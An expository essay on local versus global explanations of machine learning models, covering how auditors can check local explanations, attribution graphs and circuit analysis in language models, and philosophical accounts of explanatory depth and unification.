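The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and wants to estimate the share of cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. The auditor sees n random cases, each with its decision and explanation, but cannot choose the cases or query the model.

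The number of cases an auditor needs depends mainly on the locality λ, the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region. If a region covers 1% of cases, about ten out of 1,000 will fall in it, and the auditor can compare the explanation g_x with the decisions for those ten. If it covers one case in a million, the auditor will probably see only x in that region, and even an invented explanation can match the decision for x.

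Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two error margins allowed in the estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the required number of cases is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ. Combining one or two cases from each of thousands of regions doesn't avoid the problem. The proof constructs classifiers for which the auditor learns nothing from a region until it contains on the order of 1/ε cases.

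They also gave a method that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two margins. It uses half of the cases to test the explanations given for the other half.

The region that a local explanation covers can be tiny even for a simple model. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. A linear explanation on a ball around a point of the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The ReLU network for credit decisions discussed earlier had almost as many linear regions as there were applicants, so an auditor with those applicants' records would have almost no records to compare within most regions.

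Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. This is convincing for images and other data with many features. However, their lower bound concerns the worst case, and they accept that anchors for small tables of data can be auditable. For example, an anchor that covers a quarter of loan applicants is easy to test against decisions about other applicants. The framework excludes Shapley values because they don't specify a region where they apply, so an auditor cannot tell which other decisions they should fit.

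A low local loss also does not guarantee a good explanation, because a provider could get a loss of zero by choosing a region that contains only x and restating the decision.

An auditor who can query the model has a much easier task. About 740 random cases from a region are enough to estimate its local loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The auditor must still generate realistic cases there, which may be difficult if few real ones exist. *XAudit* (2022) considers a provider who gives true decisions but may give false anchors, and concludes that if lying is likely, it is better to ignore the anchors and audit the decisions directly. Queries cannot reveal whether all the decisions and explanations come from a different model.

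Cryptography may help with that last problem. *ExpProof* (2025) uses commitments, which can bind a provider to one model without revealing it, and zero-knowledge proofs that the provider computed a LIME explanation correctly. The proof shows that the provider followed the procedure, but the surrogate may still fit badly. For example, the line x/3 + 2, fitted to |x| with samples too far apart, would pass this check.

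## Explaining a language model on one prompt and on many

A rule such as "high income and no debts" mentions only a model's inputs and output. Someone with access to the model's internal parts can also try to explain how it computes the output from the inputs. Researchers have done this mostly with language models, which take a text, called the prompt, and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Here an explanandum is a statement such as "the model continues this prompt with 'Austin'", and an explanation can cover one prompt, a family of prompts or all prompts.

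In this field, a "feature" is a quantity inside the model, not an input such as income. Ideally, it is active only when the text involves one recognisable thing, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of features or larger components, together with the connections through which they produce an output.

### How to build an attribution graph

Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token in the text. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, in proportions called the attention pattern. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's list separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the lists. A single unit in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of how the units connect would be hard to read.

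Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to deal with this. They first train a transcoder, which imitates the MLPs with a much larger number of features, few of them active at once. In the simplest version, if x is the list of numbers that an MLP receives and y is its output, the features a and the imitation ŷ are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)
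ŷ = W_dec a,

where JumpReLU replaces every number below a threshold with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between y and ŷ, plus a penalty on active features. (In Ameisen and colleagues' version, each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.)

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a surrogate that runs on any prompt. For a small 18-layer model, the surrogate with the largest transcoder (10 million features) had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The remaining steps make the surrogate exact, but only for one prompt.

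The researchers run the original model on the prompt and hold fixed its attention patterns and the divisors it uses to rescale its numbers. An attention layer's contribution is roughly a sum of products αv, where v is the information copied from a token and α is the proportion in which the layer copies it. Both depend on the prompt. If α is 0.8 on this prompt, the product becomes 0.8v, which is linear in v. On another prompt α might be 0.1, and the formula 0.8v would be wrong.

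They then add an error term, y − ŷ, to each imitated output, so the surrogate gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms are plain numbers with no explanation of where they come from, and another prompt would need different ones.

Apart from each feature's own threshold, everything is now linear. The effect of a feature s on a later feature t is

a_s × w_{s→t},

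where a_s is the activity of s on this prompt and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct paths from s to t. These effects, together with those of the tokens and error terms, add up to the total input of t. They form the edges of the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the last step removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the chosen output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain.

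Each step therefore adds facts about one prompt to the explanation. The linear formula for an activation region of a ReLU network holds for every input in the region, but changing a prompt generally changes the attention patterns and the errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected surrogate to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

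The exact match is also no evidence that the graph is right. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error terms would supply the whole output of every MLP. The graph's predictions about the effect of making a feature more or less active could be wrong, so researchers have to test them on the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) carried out such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

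The attribution graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin, one more direct than the other. On the less direct route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to activate features for saying "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. The model then output other state capitals. In another test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento".

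The substitution is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. It also reveals a pattern that covers both the actual answer and a different one, as Buijsman asks of a counterfactual explanation. But it doesn't show that the model uses the same steps for every city. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

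Many of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose answer B, 1945, when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this to features active just after the letter B in the question, but it did not explain how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. The model does this by choosing where to attend, which the method takes as given. Error terms can hide just as much of the computation. For a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms.

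Ameisen and colleagues also tested the surrogate more systematically, by changing a feature's activity and comparing the effects in the surrogate and the original. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they have the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore show the effect of each link in a chain fairly well but the effect of the whole chain poorly.

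### Weights that stay the same on every prompt

Merging many attribution graphs can fail to give a global explanation if the features in different graphs don't match up. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although each graph seemed to contain features for saying that word.

A more direct approach uses the fixed part of the connection between two features. Let d_s be the sum of everything that feature s writes to the list of numbers before feature t reads it, and let e_t be the direction in which t reads. Their virtual weight is

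V_st = d_s · e_t,

which is the same on every prompt. An edge in an attribution graph is this weight multiplied by the activity of s, plus whatever attention layers carry from s to t.

Virtual weights are hard to read because of interference. A model represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active together. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this in a small network that compresses its features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them.

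Suppose a network represents three features with two numbers by giving them directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to itself and −½ to each of the others, although the network's task requires no connection between different features. If only the first feature is active, the sums are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. The negative weights cause errors only when two features are active at once. If both are 1, each comes out as ½ instead of 1.

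When an input has only one active feature, we can therefore ignore the negative weights. But a global description has to list them, and a reader can't tell from their size that they serve no purpose. Olah and colleagues write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference, and that interference may be the fundamental obstacle to explaining models globally.

Connections between features are easier to interpret in a narrower domain. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and found that most of the remaining connections made sense. For 36 + 59, for example, one path uses the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5, another estimates the sum, and the two combine to give 95. The virtual weights show the same arrangement across all the problems, with features for answers ending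 in 5 receiving input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This explanation is close to global for the 10,000 problems, but it covers very little of what the model does with text.

Another remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This removes many meaningless connections, but the weights then depend on the texts used to measure the activity, so the explanation is global only for texts of that kind. This method also misses inhibition, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together and the weight between them looks unimportant.

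*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model has about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" directly to an output makes "utions" more likely as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

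The researchers estimated how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities. Removing the least influential 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so the probability given to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by just under 0.1 nats, but left about 50 million of the 331 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers cut the weights to roughly the original model's parameter count, performance was much worse.

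Turner and colleagues sampled 7,765 weights and found that nearly half improved predictions on average, so better filtering is unlikely to produce a short description. They suspect the problem is the choice of features, since a model can need many connections between one set of features and few between another. They may be right, but nobody has yet found a set that needs few connections, even for a one-layer model.

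Describing some of the features globally is easier than describing all of their connections. *Circuit Insights* (2025) derived descriptions of features from the weights, without using the texts on which the features are active. The descriptions passed a check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama.

### Splitting up a network's parameters

A transcoder substitutes for a network's MLPs, whereas parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a full, though small, language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

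They write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where each term u_c v_cᵀ is a simple matrix built from two lists of numbers, and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. The terms are the same for every prompt. A second network estimates how important each term is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If term c has importance g_c, then multiplying it by any number between g_c and 1 should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. An unimportant term can thus stay, go or shrink. Training tests this with random multipliers and with multipliers chosen to do as much damage as possible.

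The requirement covers every combination of unimportant terms so that explanations of different prompts can be combined. Suppose that on prompt A, term P adds 5 to a score and term Q subtracts 5, while prompt B needs P but not Q. Keeping neither term reproduces the output for A, and keeping only P reproduces the output for B. Combining the two lists keeps P and drops Q, which makes the score for A wrong by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues' rule avoids this by counting both terms as important for A, since removing only one of them changes the score. In general, if every set that includes a prompt's important terms reproduces the output for that prompt, then merging the lists for two prompts gives a set that works for both.

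The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition produced 38,912 terms, of which 9,972 were ever noticeably important, and on average 205 were important at each token. The explanation of one output therefore uses a small subset of the terms in the global description. It also covers the attention layers, which attribution graphs don't explain.

The table shows how well the terms without the remainder Δ reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss as these terms.

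| Terms used | Loss in nats | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All terms | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important terms, with the rest reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only terms with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The terms describe the whole model quite well, but keeping only those selected for each token loses a good deal, so some of the terms marked unimportant must matter when they are all missing. A search for the most damaging combination of multipliers changed the output probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is 0 if nothing changes) of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the model's predictions had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not be desirable. Merging the lists for a few prompts is a much milder test than a deliberate attack, but merging is guaranteed to work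 only to the extent that this robustness holds.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers often explain a model on a limited set of prompts and then assume the explanation holds more widely. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 kinds, nested up to ten deep, and then simplified the numbers that determine attention.

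Reducing those numbers to four dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original model was almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new arrangements.

A simplification could also misrepresent the original model by outperforming it. One that put all the attention on the highest-scoring token matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on nesting deeper than in training. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. These simplifications had to be limited to certain inputs, and good results on familiar data did not show where the limit was.

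### Whether circuits carry over to new prompts

Recent tests ask the same question about circuits, usually with attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) and MLPs as the components. Researchers write prompts for a task and search for a small set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour when the other connections carry values from a different prompt. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

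(m(circuit) − m(no circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(no circuit)),

so 1 means that it does as well as the full model.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests circuits on variants of the tasks used to find them. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

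Researchers compared 136 pairs of prompt variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 7, neither circuit did. In the remaining 86, only one circuit worked on both variants, which makes the other a strictly local explanation relative to it, at least within those two sets of prompts and as far as faithfulness measures explanation. This suggests that how widely a circuit applies depends heavily on which prompts researchers use to find it.

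Searching on a wider range of prompts can produce a circuit that merely joins two narrower ones. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuits found on each task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. This is a new form of Hempel and Oppenheim's problem of "K and B", because the wider explanation covers more without showing that the two behaviours have anything in common.

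In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Since nobody can list every template, Wu and colleagues doubt that a comprehensive circuit for a task can be found.

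But low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it looks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and only the rarity of the tokens varied. The circuits worked about equally well on rare and common tokens, although they looked specialised for one or the other. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches on tokens of the same rarity returned different circuits. Apparently, each model has several routes to the same answer, and which one is found varies between searches.

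Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the tokens, so different templates may still use different mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that they do, because it compares the information that passes between components as well as the connections. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. In GPT-2 small, the order of the names changed what information the attention heads used to identify the recipient. Rai and colleagues tested what the circuits do, so the objection doesn't affect their failed transfers either.

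Circuits usually transfer better across milder changes of wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts did. *RESCUE* (2026) located circuits responsible for recurring reasoning errors and disabled them on rephrased versions of the same problems. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error, by an average of 15 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 46 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a circuit for subject–verb agreement scored 83% on its original template and 81% to 88% on most altered versions, but failed when an adverb was added after a distractor noun.

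Rai and colleagues score how much each connection in the model contributes on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and then find a circuit for each cluster. Like the regional methods for tabular data, this separates cases where a single explanation would blend different patterns. To test the clusters, they check whether each circuit works better on its own cluster than on the others. But the clusters are based on the model's internal activity and have no short description in terms of wording, so a reader with a new prompt has to run the model and score its connections to tell which circuit applies.

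## Whether a narrower explanation is a worse one

A circuit that works on only one family of prompts doesn't explain the whole task, but it may explain that family well. Several philosophers hold that explanations improve as they cover more, but they disagree about what an explanation should cover more of. Some of their reasons apply to machine learning models better than others.

### Questions about what would have happened

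Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, propose that an explanation is deeper the more questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. On their view, an explanation combines facts about a system with a generalisation Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and the value of Y follows from the two together. The generalisation must also meet Woodward's earlier requirement that it cover at least one case with a different outcome.

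In one of their examples, a plant's height depends on how much water and fertiliser it gets:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error.

This explains something, because we can use it to estimate how much taller the plant would have grown with more water. But it fails if someone pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would presumably cover that case too, so it would explain the height more deeply.

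An explanation often becomes deeper when it treats a background condition as a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes. Newton's laws give nearly the same relation, and they also show how it would change if the Earth had a different mass or radius. Hitchcock and Woodward think this may be the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

A narrower explanation usually lets us predict the effects of fewer changes. The Earth law from earlier sections, F = km/r², includes the Earth's mass in the constant k, so we can use it to work out how the force between Earth and Mars would change if Mars were heavier, but not if Earth were. The same thing happens with the lender's model, which approves applicants who have a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. The table compares three true explanations of why it approved someone with a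 high income, no debts and no guarantor.

| Rule | Other kinds of applicant covered | Of these, refused |
|---|---|---|
| High income and no debts: approve | 1 | 0 |
| No debts: approve if income is high, otherwise refuse | 3 | 2 |
| The lender's full rule | 7 | 5 |

The full rule is the deepest explanation. The first covers no refusals, so it fails Woodward's requirement. It still meets Hempel's requirement that an explanation show the outcome was to be expected, because a narrow law can do that as well as a wide one. The two sides disagree about what counts as an explanation, so knowing everything about the lender's model would not settle the matter.

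### Covering more systems

Hitchcock and Woodward don't think a generalisation that covers more always explains better. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases gives a law that covers both falling bodies and gases, but it explains no more about why a stone took three seconds to fall than Galileo's law does alone. They also imagine two neural circuits, one found in snails and humans and the other in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the first circuit apply to more animals, but they are no deeper if we can use them to answer only the same questions about how altering a circuit would change its behaviour. For them, depth depends only on changes to the system being explained, however many other systems the generalisation covers.

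Adding a separate law for Jupiter to the Earth law would cover six more forces, but we would learn nothing more about the force between Earth and Mars. Newton's law covers still more forces, but it explains the Earth–Mars force more deeply only because it also makes the Earth's mass a variable.

This also answers Hempel and Oppenheim's problem about explaining laws. Changing the Earth's mass would change Galileo's law, so Newton's laws show what Galileo's law depends on. Changing how gases behave would not affect how stones fall. Similarly, a rule that combines the mammogram network with an unrelated spam filter explains a grade no more deeply than the network's rule alone, because changing the filter would not change the grade.

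Giving a network a different image changes its input, so an explanation that covers more of one model's inputs will usually be deeper. But Hitchcock and Woodward require the generalisation to hold for all values close to the actual ones. They deny that a law explains anything if it agrees with Galileo's at a few chosen heights but fails at the heights in between. A table of the mammogram network's grades for its 8,677 test images has a similar fault, because it covers many inputs but doesn't show how a small change to any of them would affect the grade.

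Other philosophers value different kinds of breadth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Weslake argues that thermodynamics can explain a gas more deeply than a theory of its molecules, because thermodynamics would also apply to imaginable systems made of very different parts. Sober instead favours lower-level detail, which he thinks never makes an explanation worse, though it may explain more than anyone asked. One reply to Sober is that smoking accounts for most cases of lung cancer, while each cancer-causing chemical in tobacco smoke accounts for only some.

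Weslake and Franklin-Hall also object that Hitchcock and Woodward's standard always favours the most detailed description, because it answers the most questions. For a neural network, that description would be the full list of weights.

### The tench and the fingers

Buijsman has applied this account of depth to machine learning. One of his examples is an image classifier that learned to recognise the tench, a freshwater fish. Heatmaps showed that it relied on human fingers in the images. Anglers prize the tench, so most of the training photographs showed someone holding one.

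We could explain why a classifier labelled one photograph as a tench by pointing to the fingers in it. Buijsman prefers the broader explanation that fingers and tench appeared together in the training data, so relying on fingers was the easiest way for the classifier to become more accurate. This also explains why it would label other hand-held fish as tench. With different details, the same explanation covers why a hiring program for engineering jobs might reject women. Buijsman counts it as a virtue when one generalisation applies to several models.

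This seems to conflict with Hitchcock and Woodward, for whom the hiring program is just another system. But the broader explanation is also deeper by their standard, because it makes the training data a variable. It suggests that adding pictures of tench without fingers would make the classifier more robust, which is useful for a developer to know. The full list of weights covers every possible image but doesn't show this.

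The hiring program adds nothing to our understanding of what the tench classifier depends on. It may give us more reason to believe the generalisation, but more evidence for an explanation doesn't make it deeper. Buijsman accepts that only relevant models should count, but leaves open how to decide which ones are relevant. The explanation is also too vague for us to deduce how the classifier will label any particular photograph. It covers more models than the list of weights does, but explains each one's outputs less precisely.

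### Why a copy of the model explains poorly

The broadest accurate account of one model's outputs is a copy of the model, or a table that pairs every input with its output. Either can be used to find out what the model would do with a different input. Buijsman nevertheless thinks such an account is a poor explanation, because it applies to no other model and its variables are too specific. For an image classifier, the variables are the colour values of single pixels, but it would be more helpful to mention features such as fingers.

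Buijsman illustrates the point about variables with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet object, "because the object was red" is a better explanation than "because the object was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too. But the most general description isn't always the best. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when it gets food or a tickle on the chin. Saying that it pecked because it got "something red, or food, or a tickle" covers more cases, but food and tickling are irrelevant to what happened. He therefore wants variables that are abstract but leave out anything irrelevant to the case.

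The scarlet explanation is narrow because it includes an irrelevant detail, and local explanations of models can have the same fault. For example, it is true that the lender's model approves everyone with a high income, no debts and no guarantor, but the missing guarantor makes no difference. Dropping that condition makes the rule wider and shorter, and it stays true. Dropping "no debts" as well would make the rule wrong for some people. Changing "no debts" to "no debts or a guarantor" would cover more people accurately, but it would make the rule longer. Once a rule contains only conditions that matter, covering more cases usually makes it either longer or less accurate.

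Buijsman suggests that a small decision tree may explain a model better than a larger, somewhat more accurate one. Hitchcock and Woodward's standard doesn't obviously support this, because it ranks explanations by how many questions they answer, not how easily they answer them. His suggestion makes more sense if explanations are meant to help people understand.

### Explaining many things in the same way

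Philip Kitcher gives another reason to value breadth. He holds that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. One line of a pattern in genetics might be "organisms with two copies of A develop P", where A stands for a gene variant and P for a trait. The best set covers many phenomena with few patterns and strictly limits what can fill the blanks. Without such limits, a pattern as empty as "if p then q; p; therefore q" would seem to unify everything.

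Prasetya applies these tests to the mammogram network. The blanks take only numbers that represent pixels, so the pattern is strict enough. But the network only grades breast tissue, a small range of phenomena, and the argument needs a premise for every weight. Joining these premises into one sentence would not really reduce their number. Prasetya concludes that complex networks don't provide unifying explanations, unless someone finds a few principles from which the weights follow.

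However, the count of premises depends on what we treat as a blank. Newton's pattern leaves blanks for the masses and positions of the planets, and the premise about all networks of one design, suggested earlier in reply to Páez, leaves blanks for the weights. But leaving the weights blank makes the pattern much less strict. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* cites an experiment in which networks learned completely random labels without error. With the right weights, a pattern this flexible could produce almost any set of grades, whereas Newton's laws could not produce arbitrary orbits, whatever masses we chose. So Prasetya's objection still largely holds, because the explanation of a grade depends mostly on the weights and little on the shared pattern.

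Erasmus and Brunet reply that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. In Kitcher's theory, some sets of patterns unify more than others. They argue that a derivation from a less unifying set still explains its conclusion, though it may add less to our understanding.

Unificationists have a reason to resist this reply, one that Hitchcock and Woodward had already identified in 2003. Suppose someone explains why a man isn't pregnant by saying that he takes birth control pills. Kitcher rejects this explanation because it belongs to a less unifying set of explanations than the set in which his being male explains why he isn't pregnant. This argument works only if less unifying explanations aren't explanations at all. If they are merely worse explanations, as Erasmus and Brunet maintain, Kitcher can't exclude the pills in this way.

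The same problem arises for models. Suppose a network grades certain pixels as dense whatever day the image is uploaded. Then it is true that "the network grades every image with these pixels as dense when a doctor uploads it on a Tuesday", and this entails the grade of an image uploaded on Tuesday. We need a test of relevance to exclude the day. Hitchcock and Woodward provide one, since uploading the image on Wednesday wouldn't change the grade. Erasmus and Brunet can use that test, but then unification isn't what separates explanations from other arguments. This dispute, too, is about what counts as an explanation.

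Erasmus and Brunet also argue that interpretation methods themselves provide unification. For example, researchers can use the same procedure to approximate many different networks with decision trees. But as Buijsman points out in another context, a tree that describes one model doesn't explain another, even if the same tool can build a tree for each. The shared procedure therefore unifies the researchers' work more than the models' behaviour. Erasmus and Brunet claim only modest unification for it, which seems right.

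### Measuring unification

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply similar standards to research on the internal parts of networks. They rate circuits highly for accuracy but poorly for unification, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time, and circuits for related tasks aren't rated more highly for sharing components. A promising exception is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has seen before. There is evidence that models reuse induction heads for many tasks.

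They also propose a formula for how well an explanation E accounts for several observations together:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

Suppose E implies that a model is equally likely to have a certain component and answer two questions correctly, or to lack it and get both wrong. The probability that both answers are correct is ½, while the product of their separate probabilities is ¼. Their ratio is 2, so the score is one bit. If the answers were independent under E, the score would be zero.

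An explanation does score higher for connecting observations, but only if it leaves them uncertain. If E implies every answer with certainty, all the probabilities are 1 and the score is again zero. An exact account of a model from one simple principle would therefore score the same as a list of its correct answers, though Kitcher would consider them very different.

### Whether the model itself is unified

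Prasetya, like Erasmus and Brunet, mostly discusses networks as if they were all alike. Freeborn argues that some networks have learned one general principle, while others have learned a patchwork of separate solutions, much as a pupil might memorise sums instead of learning to add. He expects patchworks to be the norm because a large network can fit its data in many ways, and training tends to find solutions for separate groups of inputs first. Once the network gets every training example right, little pushes it towards a simpler solution.

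His main example is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers trained a small transformer on some pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. At first it got the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Researchers who examined the network found that it now turned addition into rotation. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Adding 10 and 5 means turning by 300 degrees and then by 150, for a total of 450 degrees. That is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The same procedure works for all 144 pairs. Freeborn attributes the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and to the task having a simple rule to find. He contrasts this with a 2025 finding that large language models do arithmetic with a collection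 of separate rules of thumb.

The contrast fits Freeborn's theory but doesn't isolate the cause, because the language models also had different training data and represented numbers differently. Counting a network's linear regions doesn't show whether it is a patchwork, either. For example, the sum of the absolute values of twenty variables has over a million linear regions, but one short rule describes it. Freeborn accepts that many local pieces can fit together coherently, so researchers have to examine how the network computes its outputs.

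Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that many current networks fall between memorising their answers and following a single principle, because they capture real regularities but in fragments that work only locally. If he is right, the lack of a short, broad explanation may be due to the network itself. A single principle would misdescribe a network that had only memorised its answers, and a set of narrow explanations would be more faithful without missing any deeper unity.

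Such a network is also harder to check. When one principle produces all the outputs, testing it on some inputs gives evidence about the others. In a patchwork, an explanation that passes every test in one region may give very little evidence about the next.

### Safety and the system as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a more practical case for breadth. They describe most research on explainable AI as divide and conquer, in which researchers pick a suitable method for each question and user. They argue that the resulting explanations, even taken together, don't show how the system works as a whole, and that people need to know this to predict what it will do in new situations.

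Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show what CLIP relied on, but not why. Looking inside the model, researchers found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made it easy to predict how CLIP would react to other labels. Ordinary tests hadn't revealed the weakness. Kästner and Crook ask us to imagine a similar one in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

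Safety calls for broad explanations because it depends on claims about every case of some kind, such as "The scanner never misses a gun with a label on it." Explanations of a thousand scans don't imply that claim unless the regions they cover include every possible case. An explanation of one scan can be correct without showing that the scanner will fail on the next.

But the CLIP explanation doesn't describe the whole system either. It covers many images but only a few of the model's parts. The same is true of Kästner and Crook's main case study, a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers writing in the online journal *Distill* traced how more than 50,000 parameters carry out a simple procedure, then rebuilt the circuit by setting its weights by hand. The rebuilt circuit responded to images much as the original did, which is strong evidence about one part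 of the classifier's early layers. These successes suggest that researchers can sometimes explain a dangerous behaviour for all the inputs that might cause it without first explaining everything else the model does.

Kästner and Crook also distinguish global explanations from "holistic" ones, which show how a model's parts work together. A partial dependence plot is global in the usual sense, because it describes the whole model's behavior across all inputs, but it shows almost nothing about how those parts interact.

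They accept that local methods are adequate for some questions, and that studying a model's internal organisation takes so much time and skill that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. So they disagree with people who use local methods mainly about what explanations are for. A regulator who wants to prevent accidents and an applicant who wants to understand a refusal can reasonably ask for different kinds of explanation.

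### The case for narrow explanations

European law gives the applicant some support. In a case about automated credit assessments by Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. Merely handing over the algorithm would not be concise and intelligible enough. The ruling concerns what companies must tell people, so it can't settle what counts as an explanation, but it shows that the broadest account of a model may be the wrong one for the person affected.

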